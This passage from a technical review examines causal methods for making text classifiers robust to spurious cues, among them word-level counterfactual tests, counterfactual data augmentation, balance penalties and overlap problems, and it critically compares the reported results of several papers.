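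Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, rank words by how strongly the classifier's loss responds to them. They replace the top word with four alternatives from BERT and run the classifier on the four resulting texts. If the predicted labels split evenly between the classes, they accept the word as causal. Otherwise they try the next word. In a sentence saying that celebrity cameos do not guarantee laughs, the ranking alone picked "celebrity", and adding the test changed the choice to "not".

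Choi and colleagues describe this test as estimating an individual treatment effect and cite Shalit and colleagues for the concept, but they take little else from that work. C2L has no separate heads for treated and untreated texts and no balance penalty, so Shalit and colleagues' error bound doesn't apply to it.

The outcomes in the test are also predictions by the classifier that needs correcting. Using four replacements reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the classifier has learned to associate two of the four replacement names with good films and two with bad ones, "Spielberg" will pass the test.

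### From a list of words to a classifier

The simplest way to use such a list is to delete the suspicious words. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) reports that removing words in order of their predicted probability of being spurious improves worst-case accuracy.

Wang and colleagues, who gave the Spielberg example, keep every word but penalise the weights unequally. Annotators list causal words C and spurious words S, which leaves the remaining words R. A logistic regression then minimises

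classification loss + (λ_c/|C|) Σ w² over C + (λ_s/|S|) Σ w² over S + (λ_r/|R|) Σ w² over R.

If λ_c is zero and the other two are large, a heavy weight on "interesting" costs nothing and a heavy weight on "Spielberg" costs a lot. The researchers tested this on original reviews and on copies that people had revised to reverse the verdict:

| Treatment of the words | IMDB, original | IMDB, revised | Kindle, original | Kindle, revised |
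|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for all | 84.5% | 56.7% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
| Spurious words deleted | 83.5% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 51.0% |
| Penalty on spurious words | 83.8% | 63.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% |
| Penalty on all but causal words | 84.3% | 70.0% | 85.5% | 64.1% |

The ordinary classifier did worse than chance on the revised Kindle reviews. The best results came from penalising every word outside the causal list. This doesn't require anyone to know the cues, so "Spielberg" would get a small weight even if nobody had noticed the name. A balance penalty needs the cue but no list of core words. However, the causal-list penalty acts on the weights of individual words, which BERT doesn't have, and in their text experiments Wang and colleagues tested it only with logistic regression.

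C2L does work with BERT. For each text, Choi and colleagues make one copy with the causal word masked and another with some other word masked, then add the penalty

max(0, 1 + d(text, copy without the other word) − d(text, copy without the causal word)),

where d is the distance between two representations. This shapes Φ(x), as the 2016 penalty does, but it compares versions of a single text, whereas a balance penalty compares the distributions of two groups.

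Training with C2L on 1,707 original IMDB reviews raised BERT's accuracy on the revised reviews from 89.3% to 92.6%. The drop to recover was small, since ordinary BERT scored only 1.3 points lower on revised reviews than on original ones. On revised sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.5%, with a spread of about two points across three runs. The gains ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 points when the researchers trained on one kind of text, such as food reviews, and tested on another, such as film reviews.

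### Matching an effect instead of removing it

Some words should get some weight in a classifier but get too much, and sorting words into causal and spurious doesn't account for them. For example, many IMDB reviewers write a score such as "8/10" in the text. The score helps when the prose is ambiguous, but a classifier that relies on it too much will get some clearly negative reviews wrong. Bansal and Sharma therefore estimate the effect of such a feature and train the classifier to give it that much influence.

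The direct way to estimate the effect, which they trace to Shalit and colleagues, is to fit a model g(X, T) and average the difference g(X, 1) − g(X, 0). If the feature usually appears in texts that are positive for other reasons, g may give it too much credit. A correction uses the model's errors:

effect = average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + average of α × (Y − g(X, T)).

The weight α is usually 1/P for texts with the feature and −1/(1 − P) for texts without it, where P is the probability that a text like this one contains the feature. If P is 2%, a single error counts fifty times, which makes the estimate erratic. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to output α directly, by minimising the average of

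α(X, T)² − 2 × [α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)].

In theory the minimum gives the same weights. In practice it avoids estimating P and then dividing by it.

To check the estimates, they added an artificial word with a known effect to online comments. In the hardest setting, the word had an effect of 50 percentage points and the overlap was only 1%. With BERT, the direct estimate was off by 20 points, the estimate that divides by P was off by 47, and theirs was off by 1.4. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, their estimate was off by 16 points, so the method isn't reliable when overlap is this poor.

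One way to enforce a feature's estimated effect τ is to penalize (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)². Setting τ = 0 encourages counterfactual invariance to that feature. In their main experiments, Bansal and Sharma instead add copies of the training texts with the feature switched, and the larger the estimated effect, the more likely a copy is to get a new label.

They tested this on IMDB reviews with a numerical score as the feature, and on a selection of comments where "kill" went with toxicity:

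| Training method | Scores, overall | Scores, worst group | "Kill", overall | "Kill", worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 5.8% | 79.4% | 5.8% |
| Estimated effect | 89.4% | 15.3% | 79.7% | 10.1% |
| Effect set to zero | 89.3% | 33.3% | 78.9% | 11.6% |
| Feature deleted | 78.7% | 69.3% | 78.4% | 15.2% |
| GroupDRO | 82.3% | 55.6% | 73.2% | 44.9% |

GroupDRO trains the network to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst, and it requires the feature to be recorded. Bansal and Sharma stress the trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and feature. Their method is attractive by that standard, since it improves average group accuracy without hurting overall accuracy. They also claim in a caption that it has the highest average group accuracy on IMDB, but their own table contradicts this. Deleting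 the score gives an average of 76.8%, compared with 63.4% for the estimated effect and 68.0% for the zero effect. An accuracy of 15% on the worst group also offers little protection to an analyst who expects the cue to reverse.

The comments also show that deleting a word may achieve little. Without "kill", the classifier still labeled only 15.2% of the harmless comments in that group correctly, presumably because the surrounding words carry much of the same information.

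A correct estimate wouldn't settle which effects a classifier should copy, either. In the toxicity data, Bansal and Sharma estimate that "gay" raises the probability of a toxic label by 22 points and "black" by 13, while "guys" has almost no effect. They suspect the annotators were biased. A classifier trained to match those effects would reproduce the bias, so someone has to decide to set them to zero. τ is also one number for all texts, although "8/10" was kept because it helps in some reviews and misleads in others.

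### Necessity and sufficiency

Average effects also shrink when several words in a text support the same label. In a review that calls a film "excellent and marvelous", removing either adjective leaves a positive review, so each seems to have little effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Kindle reviews. A positive word had an average effect of 0.55 when the rest of the text had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but only 0.24 when positive words outnumbered negative ones by three. A method that keeps only words with large effects could therefore discard genuine sentiment words.

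They rank words by two other quantities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a text with the word and a given label would lose that label if the word were missing. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word would change the label of a text that lacks it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) had already defined both for features of text and noted that they depend on the feature's context.

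Both quantities concern what would happen to one text under two conditions, so data alone don't determine them. Cheng and colleagues assume that, given the rest of the text, the presence of the word is independent of the label the text would have with or without it. They also assume *monotonicity*, which means that a word never pushes the label up in one text and down in another. If p₁ is the probability of a positive label with a positive word and p₀ the probability without it, then

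necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Necessity and sufficiency each put the ordinary effect, p₁ − p₀, on a different scale. Suppose "excellent" raises the probability of a positive label from 50% to 90% in a plain sentence and from 90% to 98% in one that already contains "marvelous". The effect falls from 0.40 to 0.08, and necessity falls slightly more steeply, from 0.44 to 0.08. Sufficiency stays at 0.80, so it still identifies the word as important in the second sentence. But sufficiency divides the effect by 1 − p₀, which is only 0.10 there, so small errors in the estimated probabilities change it a lot. If the estimate of p₁ were 96% instead of 98%, sufficiency would drop to 0.60. The algorithm reduces this problem by averaging the sufficiency of positive words over negative texts, where competing positive words are rarer.

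Monotonicity is plausible for "excellent" but implausible for "not", which makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. Words like "not" are also the ones that matter most in the sentence-pair data.

Once the words are ranked, training resembles C2L. A text's representation should stay close to that of a copy without the spurious words and move away from that of a copy without the causal ones. (The printed loss has the signs the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

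Cheng and colleagues trained three language models on one of three review collections and tested them on another. Averaged over the six pairings, their method improved BERT by 2.4 points over ordinary training, compared with 1.5 for a baseline built on TARNet, Shalit and colleagues' two-headed network without the balance penalty. The new method came first in 14 of the 18 comparisons. These tests change the texts' subject matter and style together, so they don't measure how the classifier would handle the reversal of a single cue.

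Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, apply the same two concepts, necessity and sufficiency, to the features in BERT's last layer. Their Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier first fine-tunes BERT with a penalty that makes those features less correlated with one another. It then freezes everything except the final weights and retrains them with a term meant to favour features that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. The retraining also gives more weight to the texts that the first model got wrong, treating them as the rare group within each label because the cue itself is not recorded.

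| Method | Cue on record in training | Toxic comments | MNLI | Yelp | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 57.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| AFR | no | 68.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| Zhou and Zhu | no | 70.7% | 75.2% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 69.9% | 77.7% | – | – |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. AFR is an earlier method that retrains the last layer with more weight on texts the model handles badly. Zhou and Zhu ran each of their own experiments with only one random seed, so gains of one or two points over AFR may not replicate. Overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.0% on the comments and from 82.4% to 80.7% on MNLI.

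The contribution of necessity and sufficiency to these results is doubtful. The retraining uses a lower bound on the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient, and the paper prints this bound as

P(correct label with the feature) − P(wrong label without it).

If a feature is irrelevant and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with or without it, the formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the true effect is zero. If removing the feature lowered that probability to 0.2, the formula would give only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Subtracting the probability of the *correct* label without the feature would give the expected values, 0 and 0.7. The formula may be a misprint. If the experiments used the printed version, though, the term rewarded predictions that change little when any one feature is removed, which might well help robustness but has little to do with selecting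 causal features.

On the Yelp data, combining less correlated features with reweighted examples raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 87.0%. Adding the extra term raised it to 88.7%.

### Writing the missing texts

Adding edited texts to the training data is called *counterfactual data augmentation*. In the film reviews, an edit could either add or delete the director's name and keep the label, or reverse both the verdict and the label and keep the name. Adding one perfectly edited copy of every review, by either method, makes each combination of label and name presence 25% of the data, while the wording stays 80% reliable.

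Reweighting produces the same proportions but cuts the effective sample size to 36%. Adding edited copies of 1,000 reviews keeps all the originals at full weight. The resulting 2,000 texts provide less information than 2,000 separate reviews because the copies aren't independent of the originals, but the results don't depend on a handful of rare reviews.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) make this argument about sample size in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. They predicted diagnoses from clinical notes, with the caregiver who wrote the note as the cue, and used a language model to rewrite notes as other caregivers might have written them. Training on the rewritten notes gave better accuracy on shifted data than baselines that, like balance penalties, look for a predictor invariant to the cue. The comparison depends on the rewritten notes preserving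 the medical facts.

Wang and Culotta find causal words by matching, then replace each one with an antonym from an online dictionary and flip the review's label. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive example when "interesting" replaces "boring". "Free" now appears in both classes, and its coefficient shrinks from −1.41 to −0.92 without anyone having to identify it as a cue.

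They tested a logistic regression on original and revised reviews:

| Texts added in training | IMDB, original | IMDB, revised | Kindle, original | Kindle, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Generated, causal words from matching | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Generated, words annotated among top coefficients | 76.0% | 81.8% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| Generated, words annotated in whole vocabulary | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
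| Written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% | – | – |

The annotated lists are short, with 65 words among the top coefficients on IMDB and 282 in the whole vocabulary. In a separate test, accuracy levelled off after about 100 words, and listing that many is far less work than rewriting 1,707 reviews.

Augmentation also enlarges the training set, so Wang and Culotta repeated the comparison with the augmented data cut to the original size. On the full-length IMDB reviews, including texts generated from the annotated words among the top coefficients lowered accuracy on original reviews from 81.6% to 68.9% but raised it on revised reviews from 61.5% to 80.3%. The gain on revised reviews therefore doesn't come from having more data. Wang and Culotta describe the effect of controlling for size as minor, within four points, but it lowered accuracy on the original IMDB reviews by seven to nine points in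 all three generated versions.

### Why accuracy on original reviews falls

Wang and Culotta attribute the loss of accuracy on original reviews to the cues. "Free" is still associated with negative reviews in the original test data, so a classifier that relies on it less loses some accuracy there. Some such loss is unavoidable, as it is with a balance penalty.

But giving up the cues can't explain a loss of 12.7 points. With the same amount of training data, reviews revised by people gave 80.7% accuracy on original reviews and 84.8% on revised ones. The human revisions lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than one point and raised it on revised reviews by more than the generated texts did. If giving up the cues were the main cause, the human revisions should have lowered accuracy on original reviews at least as much as the generated texts did.

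Poor edits are a more likely explanation. A full-length review can call a film "boring" once and then criticize it for three more paragraphs. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" and flipping the label produces a review that is labeled positive but is still mostly complaints. The antonyms are also imprecise, such as "inferior" for "fantastic" and "pleasant dialogue" for "terrible dialogue".

Longer word lists do not solve the problem. On Kindle, expanding the list from the words with the top coefficients to the whole vocabulary raised accuracy on revised reviews by six points but lowered it on original reviews by 13.

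### What faithful edits require

The two kinds of edit fail in different ways. Suppose an edit is meant to switch the director's name but fails in 20% of film reviews, perhaps because those reviews also call him "the man who made Jaws". The name then agrees with the label in 58% of the combined data, while the wording is 80% reliable, so the classifier would still follow the wording.

If the edit is instead meant to reverse the verdict and fails in 20% of reviews, the name remains equally common in both classes, but the wording becomes only 74% reliable. Flawed edits of the verdict damage the core signal, which fits the losses that Wang and Culotta saw, whereas flawed edits of the name leave some of the cue in place.

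The practical choice of approach therefore depends on what the analyst knows. A hospital site or a product category is usually on record, so a balance penalty needs no extra annotation, nor does it require a way to rewrite a text to change its site. Using word effects requires a feature that someone can switch on and off, and estimates that stay reliable when the word nearly always appears in similar contexts. Some cues are not individual words. In Zhou and Zhu's Yelp data, low-rated reviews imitate Hemingway and high-rated ones imitate Shakespeare, and a list of antonyms can't turn one style into the other. A language model might rewrite the style, but someone would have to check that the review still expressed the same opinion.

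Even careful human edits may not help a classifier on other data. The revised reviews that Wang and Culotta used for testing came from the same crowdsourcing project as the human-written training revisions, so a classifier can score well partly by learning how those workers reverse a verdict. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) looked beyond such test sets using revised pairs from SNLI, and reported their result in the title, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. One plausible reason is that minimal edits change only a few words, so a thousand revised texts add less variety than a thousand new ones. That may cancel out the benefit of weakening the cues.

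## Lost information and missing overlap

A balance penalty doesn't require anyone to rewrite reviews, but it can fail even when the analyst has picked the right cue and recorded it correctly. One reason is that the 2016 method works best with overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of getting either drug. Texts can violate this condition completely. For example, a film review either names the director or doesn't, so given the text, the probability of that cue is either 0 or 1.

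### Pairs that never occur

In the drug example, the counterfactual domain contains many pairs that are rare in the recorded data, such as older patients on drug B. If the treatment t is instead whether a review names the director, the counterfactual domain contains only impossible pairs, such as a review that names him paired with t = 0, the value for reviews that don't. The factual and counterfactual domains then have no pairs in common, so no weights can turn one into the other.

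Missing overlap undermines the nearest-neighbour part of the 2016 bound, where the allowance for each missing outcome is K times the distance to the nearest neighbour in the other group. With overlap, a larger data set contains closer neighbours, so the allowance shrinks towards zero. But when a review names the director, its neighbour in the other group never does. If x is a list of word counts, the distance between them is at least 1, however many reviews there are. K had to be at least 0.7 in the "interesting" and "boring" example, so the allowance can't fall below 0.7, which is large for a label that ranges from 0 to 1.

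The nearest-neighbour term can also harm training. Suppose each neighbour matches the review's wording perfectly. Praising reviews with the name are positive 97% of the time, and their neighbours, praising reviews without it, are positive 31% of the time. The term therefore trains the network to lower its prediction from 97% to 31% when t switches, even though the classifier should lose this dependence on the name.

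An analyst could delete the director's name from x before looking for neighbours, which would allow a distance of zero. But other words may still identify him, such as the titles of his films or the names of actors he often casts.

### Overlap with many words

Overlap can fail even when no single word reveals the cue. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study *strict overlap* in their paper *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. Strict overlap requires every unit's probability of treatment to lie between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero. Many estimators of treatment effects need this stronger condition because they divide by that probability.

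Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict a unit's group from its covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. An analyst can therefore use a classifier's accuracy to put an upper limit on η. For example, if a model can use the remaining words to predict with 95% accuracy whether a review named the director, η is at most 5%.

Small differences between the groups add up quickly. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and each word in a certain set appears in 30% of the reviews that name the director and 20% of the others, independently of the other words. One such word is weak evidence of which group a review belongs to. With 100 of them, the best possible guess is right about 88% of the time, and with 1,000, more than 99.9% of the time.

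D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under strict overlap, the average difference between the groups' covariate means must approach zero as the number of covariates grows, unless the covariates are strongly correlated. Words are somewhat correlated, since "blood" and "scream" both tend to appear in text about horror films, so the 1,000 words in the example would reveal less in practice. Still, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the implied balance a strong requirement for observational studies with many covariates.

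Collecting fewer covariates to improve overlap is risky. Researchers record many covariates because an effect estimate is credible only if they include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Adding covariates makes that assumption more plausible but makes overlap less plausible.

The problem goes away if treatment depends only on a short summary of the covariates and overlap holds for that summary. The 2016 News experiment could have overlap despite its 3,477-word vocabulary because the choice of device depended on an article's topics. When the cue is part of the text, however, any summary that explains which texts got the "treatment" has to include the cue.

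### Adjusting for two predictions

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a way to estimate the effect of a property that the text reveals. Their example is how a polite tone affects the time an email takes to get a reply. The topic influences both tone and reply time, so the estimate has to adjust for it. Adjusting for the whole text would account for the topic, which nobody has recorded, but the text also reveals the tone.

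The text can be divided into a part that only the tone influences, a part that only other properties such as topic influence, and a part that both influence. The part that depends on tone alone isn't a source of confounding, so the adjustment can leave it out. The remaining text may then no longer determine the tone with certainty.

Gui and Veitch prove that adjusting for two numbers is enough, so no one has to find these parts in the text. The numbers are Q₀(X) and Q₁(X), the expected reply times for email X if its tone were rude or polite, respectively, with the other parts held fixed. Suppose complaints take 10 hours to answer if they are rude and 8 if they are polite, while requests take 5 and 3. Every complaint then has the pair (10, 8) and every request has (5, 3), whatever its tone. If 30% of complaints and 80% of requests are polite, both tones occur with both pairs, so overlap holds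 again.

In this example, if half the emails are complaints, polite emails get a reply after 4.4 hours on average and rude ones after 8.9, a difference of 4.5 hours. Adjusting for the pair, by comparing only emails that share it, gives the true difference of 2 hours.

In practice, Gui and Veitch estimate the effect in these steps:

1. Train DistilBERT with one head that predicts the outcome for polite emails and another that predicts it for rude ones.
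2. Use the two predictions for each email to estimate g, the probability that an email with those predictions is polite.
3. Compare the polite emails' outcomes with their predicted outcomes under a rude tone, and correct for the model's errors on emails that really were rude.

The third step computes

(1/n₁) × [Σ (Y − Q₀) over polite emails − Σ g/(1 − g) × (Y − Q₀) over rude emails],

where n₁ is the number of polite emails. A rude email counts more if its predictions resemble those of polite emails. At g = 0.5 its weight is 1, and at g = 0.99 it is 99, so poor overlap still makes the estimate unstable.

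Gui and Veitch also give DistilBERT a third head, which predicts the tone from the shared representation. A balance penalty would instead train the representation to remove information about the tone. They want to keep this information because training might otherwise discard the part of the text that both tone and topic influence. The later reduction to two numbers removes the excess information.

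Correcting for errors lets the method work with a less accurate language model. The outcome model's error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), a rate at which halving the error takes 16 times as much data. A simpler estimator, which just averages Q₁ − Q₀, gives valid confidence intervals by the natural method only if the error shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). In Gui and Veitch's experiments, the simpler estimator's intervals almost never contained the true effect, and their own method greatly reduced the bias and improved the intervals.

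The method's weak point is that each head trains on only one tone. It needs the polite head's prediction for rude emails too, but the data doesn't show how that head should react to rude wording. If the head reacts strongly, the two predictions reveal the tone and g moves close to 0 or 1, which an analyst can at least see. The theorem assumes that readers always perceive the tone the writer intended and that the rest of the text leaves the tone uncertain.

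A classifier could average its two heads' predictions, weighting each by how common its cue value is, as in back-door adjustment. But the theorem covers only outcomes that a reader produces in response to the text, so it doesn't apply to star ratings.

### Two balanced representations with opposite results

Shalit and colleagues' error bound also assumes an *invertible* representation, in which no two inputs share the same Φ(x). Such a representation keeps all the information in the input, which conflicts with the aim of removing a cue. For example, one can always recover from a review's representation whether the review names the director. A penalty can move the two groups' representations closer together, but later layers can magnify the remaining gap.

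If the representation doesn't have to be invertible, the network can drop the cue, but it can also drop the core signal. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, construct a case in which the usual objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. They study methods that balance labelled training data against unlabelled test data, so their two groups are data sets rather than texts with and without a cue.

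Their example also works with film reviews. Suppose the wording is perfectly reliable, unlike in the main example, so praising reviews are always positive and critical ones always negative. Half of the reviews are praising, both in training and at test. Only the critical reviews name the director in training, while only the praising ones do at test.

A representation that contains just the wording has the same distribution in both data sets, half praising and half critical. So does a representation that contains just the name, since half of the reviews name the director in each. Both also fit the training data without error. The rule for the wording is "praising means positive", and the rule for the name is "no name means positive". At test, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. (The printed example uses the same threshold for both features. The cue needs the reversed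 one, or it gets every training example wrong.)

The objective, training error plus α times the distance between the data sets, is therefore zero for both representations whatever α is, and more data wouldn't help. This happens even though covariate shift holds (a review's wording determines its label in both data sets) and there is a perfectly balanced representation with no test error.

Comparing reviews with and without the name doesn't help here either. In training, the name and the wording split the reviews into the same two groups, so the marginal penalty is equally large for both features. A conditional penalty has nothing to compare because no positive reviews contain the name. The analyst needs training reviews that don't follow this pattern, or some other reason to believe that the wording matters.

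### Where the error goes

The standard bound for this kind of training does contain the missing information, in a term that nobody can measure:

test error ≤ training error + distance + joint error.

The distance is the largest change, between training and test, in how often two candidate rules disagree. The joint error is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule can achieve. For rules that use one of the two features, the terms are as follows:

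| Features in the representation | Training error | Distance | Joint error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and name | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Wording only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With both features, the rule based on the wording and the rule based on the name always agree in training and never agree at test, so the distance is 1. Dropping either feature reduces the distance to 0. But dropping the wording also raises the joint error from 0 to 1, because any rule that then classifies a kind of review correctly in training misclassifies it at test.

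Johansson and colleagues prove that passing inputs through a representation never increases the distance or decreases the joint error, compared with using the full inputs. Balancing can therefore reduce the part of the bound that appears in the training objective while increasing the part that doesn't. The 2016 bound has the same weakness, since its joint error also depends on Φ and on unobserved outcomes.

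### Matching supports instead of densities

Their other criticism is that balance is often a stricter requirement than a model needs. Suppose 90% of the training reviews are about dramas and 10% about comedies, and the shares are reversed at test. The training data contain both genres, so with enough reviews a model can learn both, and weighting dramas by 1/9 and comedies by 9 reproduces the test mix. A balance penalty still discourages the network from representing genre, because the shares differ between training and test.

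Now suppose all the training reviews are about dramas, and a third of the test reviews are about comedies. The model has never seen a comedy review, yet the two distributions differ less than in the first case. Measured as the share of reviews that would have to change genre, the difference is 33% rather than 80%. Johansson and colleagues show the same reversal for MMD in two simulated problems, over a range of kernel bandwidths.

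They propose to compare *supports*, the sets of inputs that can occur, instead of densities, which measure how often they occur. Their bound is

test error ≤ weighted training error + M × lack of support + information loss,

where M is the largest possible loss on one example. The lack of support counts test examples only where training examples are too rare, so it is zero for the first pair of data sets and one-third for the second. The weights correct for the remaining differences in frequency. The information loss measures how much more the representation's omissions hurt at test than in training. It is zero for an invertible representation, but in general nobody can compute it without test labels. In the example with the reversed name, a representation that contains just the name makes the two other terms zero and the information loss 1.

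Johansson and colleagues suggest training the network to reconstruct its input, to limit the information loss. This has a drawback for text, because a representation that retains enough information to reconstruct the review also contains the cue.

In their experiments, they trained an adversarial network on labelled handwritten digits and gradually removed some digits, such as all the zeros, from the unlabelled target set. The training data still covered everything in the target, so ordinary training should do well, but the adversarial network got steadily worse as more digits were removed. When the target images also had photographs as backgrounds, the adversary helped while few digits were missing, but eventually gave no advantage over ordinary training as more were removed.

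They then kept each representation fixed and fitted a new final classifier with target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so most of the information about the digits had survived. The damage probably came from lining up the wrong digits with each other. This failure differs from the loss of the core signal in the film reviews, and a reconstruction term wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

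The digits with photographic backgrounds also show that a classifier can sometimes work despite missing support. No such image appears among the plain digits, but earlier studies that Johansson and colleagues cite reached over 55% accuracy by training on plain digits alone and over 80% by adding unlabelled target images. With target labels, accuracy was over 95%. A network can extrapolate if it finds features that work in both sets, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

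### Confounding that the representation creates

When estimating treatment effects, removing the wrong information from a representation causes *representation-induced confounding bias*. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) defines this bias among patients who share a representation. It is the gap between their true average treatment effect and the difference in outcome between the treated and untreated patients.

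In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 older patients and 10 of the 100 younger ones got drug A. Suppose drug A lowers everyone's blood sugar by 10 mg/dL more than drug B, and older patients start out 30 mg/dL higher. A representation that omits age is perfectly balanced if age is the only difference between the groups. But the patients on drug A are mostly older, which raises their average by 24 mg/dL relative to the patients on drug B. Drug A therefore appears to raise blood sugar by 14 mg/dL relative to drug B, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

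Which information a representation can safely drop depends on its role:

- Features that influence only the treatment, called *instruments*, and pure noise can go without any bias.
- Features that influence only the outcome can go too, but the estimates become averages over larger groups of patients.
- Confounders such as age, which influence both, generally have to stay.

A balance penalty discourages the representation from encoding instruments and confounders alike, because both make the groups differ. Only the prediction loss favors keeping the confounders, and the penalty outweighs it when its weight α is large enough.

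Melnychuk and colleagues put bounds on the bias, since they can't calculate it exactly. They estimate the odds of treatment from the full record and from the representation, and find the largest factor Γ by which the two differ. For the older patients on drug A, the odds are 9 to 1 from the record but 1 to 1 from a representation without age, so Γ is 9. A larger Γ gives a wider range of possible effects. If the range includes zero, their method postpones the decision on whether to treat. The range can be wider than necessary, because dropping an instrument increases Γ even though it is harmless.

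They compared networks with and without a penalty by how often treatment decisions based on the estimated effect were wrong. The figures below are for the largest representation tried on each data set, with no decisions postponed. HC-MNIST uses 785 features from images of digits, with simulated treatments and outcomes.

| Penalty | α | Simulated data | HC-MNIST | IHDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TARNet) | 0 | 9.8% | 11.0% | 2.9% |
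| MMD | 0.1 | 11.9% | 11.7% | 2.0% |
| MMD | 0.5 | 17.9% | 12.9% | 2.2% |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 10.9% | 31.2% | 1.8% |
| Wasserstein | 2 | 13.2% | 31.8% | 2.1% |

Every penalty helped on IHDP but hurt on the other two datasets. On HC-MNIST, the Wasserstein penalty nearly tripled the error rate and did worse than a simple nearest-neighbour method, which got 22% of decisions wrong. The table shows that success on IHDP, the benchmark behind much of the early evidence for balancing, is a poor guide to results on other data. It doesn't show which distance is better, because the values of α aren't comparable between MMD and Wasserstein.

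### When balancing helps

Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, explain the difference by how each part of the objective changes the distances between patients. The prediction loss spreads out patients whose outcomes differ, which makes the outcome a smoother function of the representation. The balance penalty squeezes together patients from regions where nearly everyone got the same treatment. They prove versions of both tendencies under mild conditions on the network.

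If outcomes vary a lot in regions with poor overlap, reducing one part of the objective increases the other. Balancing therefore relies on the assumption that outcomes or treatment effects vary little in those regions. An instrument satisfies this assumption. If doctors at one clinic nearly always prescribe drug A, and the clinic has no other influence on blood sugar, the network can merge the clinics without making its predictions worse. Age in the example above violates the assumption. This agrees with Johansson and colleagues' explanation of the weak result on Jobs.

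Making the representation invertible avoids the confounding bias but doesn't remove this conflict. It also prevents the network from reducing a long record to the few features that matter, which is one of the main reasons to learn a representation.

Melnychuk and colleagues recommend *OR-learners* instead. These learn a representation without needing a penalty, and separately estimate the outcomes and the probability of treatment. They then fit a final model on the representation, using a loss that corrects for errors in those estimates. Gui and Veitch's third step uses the same kind of correction. Even if a representation has lost a confounder, the correction can still use the full record.

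Melnychuk and colleagues tested this on 77 data sets from a 2016 competition, each with 4,802 units, 82 covariates and simulated outcomes. For individual effects, OR-learners beat the balanced CFR networks in 67% to 75% of runs. OR-learners also improved on balanced networks on simulated data with two covariates. The penalty helped on IHDP, where Melnychuk and colleagues believe the assumption about overlap holds.

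The result on the 77 data sets is weaker evidence against balancing than it looks, because OR-learners also beat TARNet, which has no penalty, in 67% to 69% of runs. They beat the 2016 network, BNN, more often when it had no penalty (79% to 84%) than in its balanced versions (69% to 78%). These comparisons mostly show the value of the correction. The case that balancing itself does harm rests more on the theory and on results such as those for HC-MNIST, where only α changes.

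### The case for balancing in small samples

A biased estimate can be better than an unbiased one if it varies less. Suppose older patients in the drug example start out only 2 mg/dL higher instead of 30, and individual results have a standard deviation of 30. An estimate for older patients that uses age compares 90 people on drug A with 10 on drug B, so its standard error is 10. An estimate that ignores age compares 100 people on each drug. Its bias is 1.6, but its standard error is only 4.2, so its typical error is about 4.5.

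With 100 times as many patients, the estimate that uses age has a typical error of 1.0, while the one that ignores it has an error of 1.7, nearly all of it bias. So a penalty that helps in a study of a few hundred people can be harmful in a large one. IHDP is fairly small, with 672 children for training in these experiments.

In both papers, Melnychuk and colleagues accept lower variance as the reason for balancing. Makar and colleagues show that exact balance limits a linear classifier's capacity to fit noise, which is a similar reason for balancing in classifiers. Text data sets are often much larger than IHDP, but their rarest combination of cue and label can still have about as few examples as IHDP.

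### What carries over to text classifiers

A classifier that ignores the director's name doesn't have to estimate the name's effect on the label, so it doesn't need overlap given the whole text. It does need exceptions to the pattern in the training data. Veitch and colleagues' worst-case guarantee and Makar and colleagues' reweighting both depend on such exceptions, and the main film-review example contains them. In that example, 74% of praising reviews name the director and 26% don't, so overlap also holds given the core signal. The strict-overlap results matter again if the analyst uses propensity weights based on the text, or tries to estimate a word's effect as Bansal and Sharma do.

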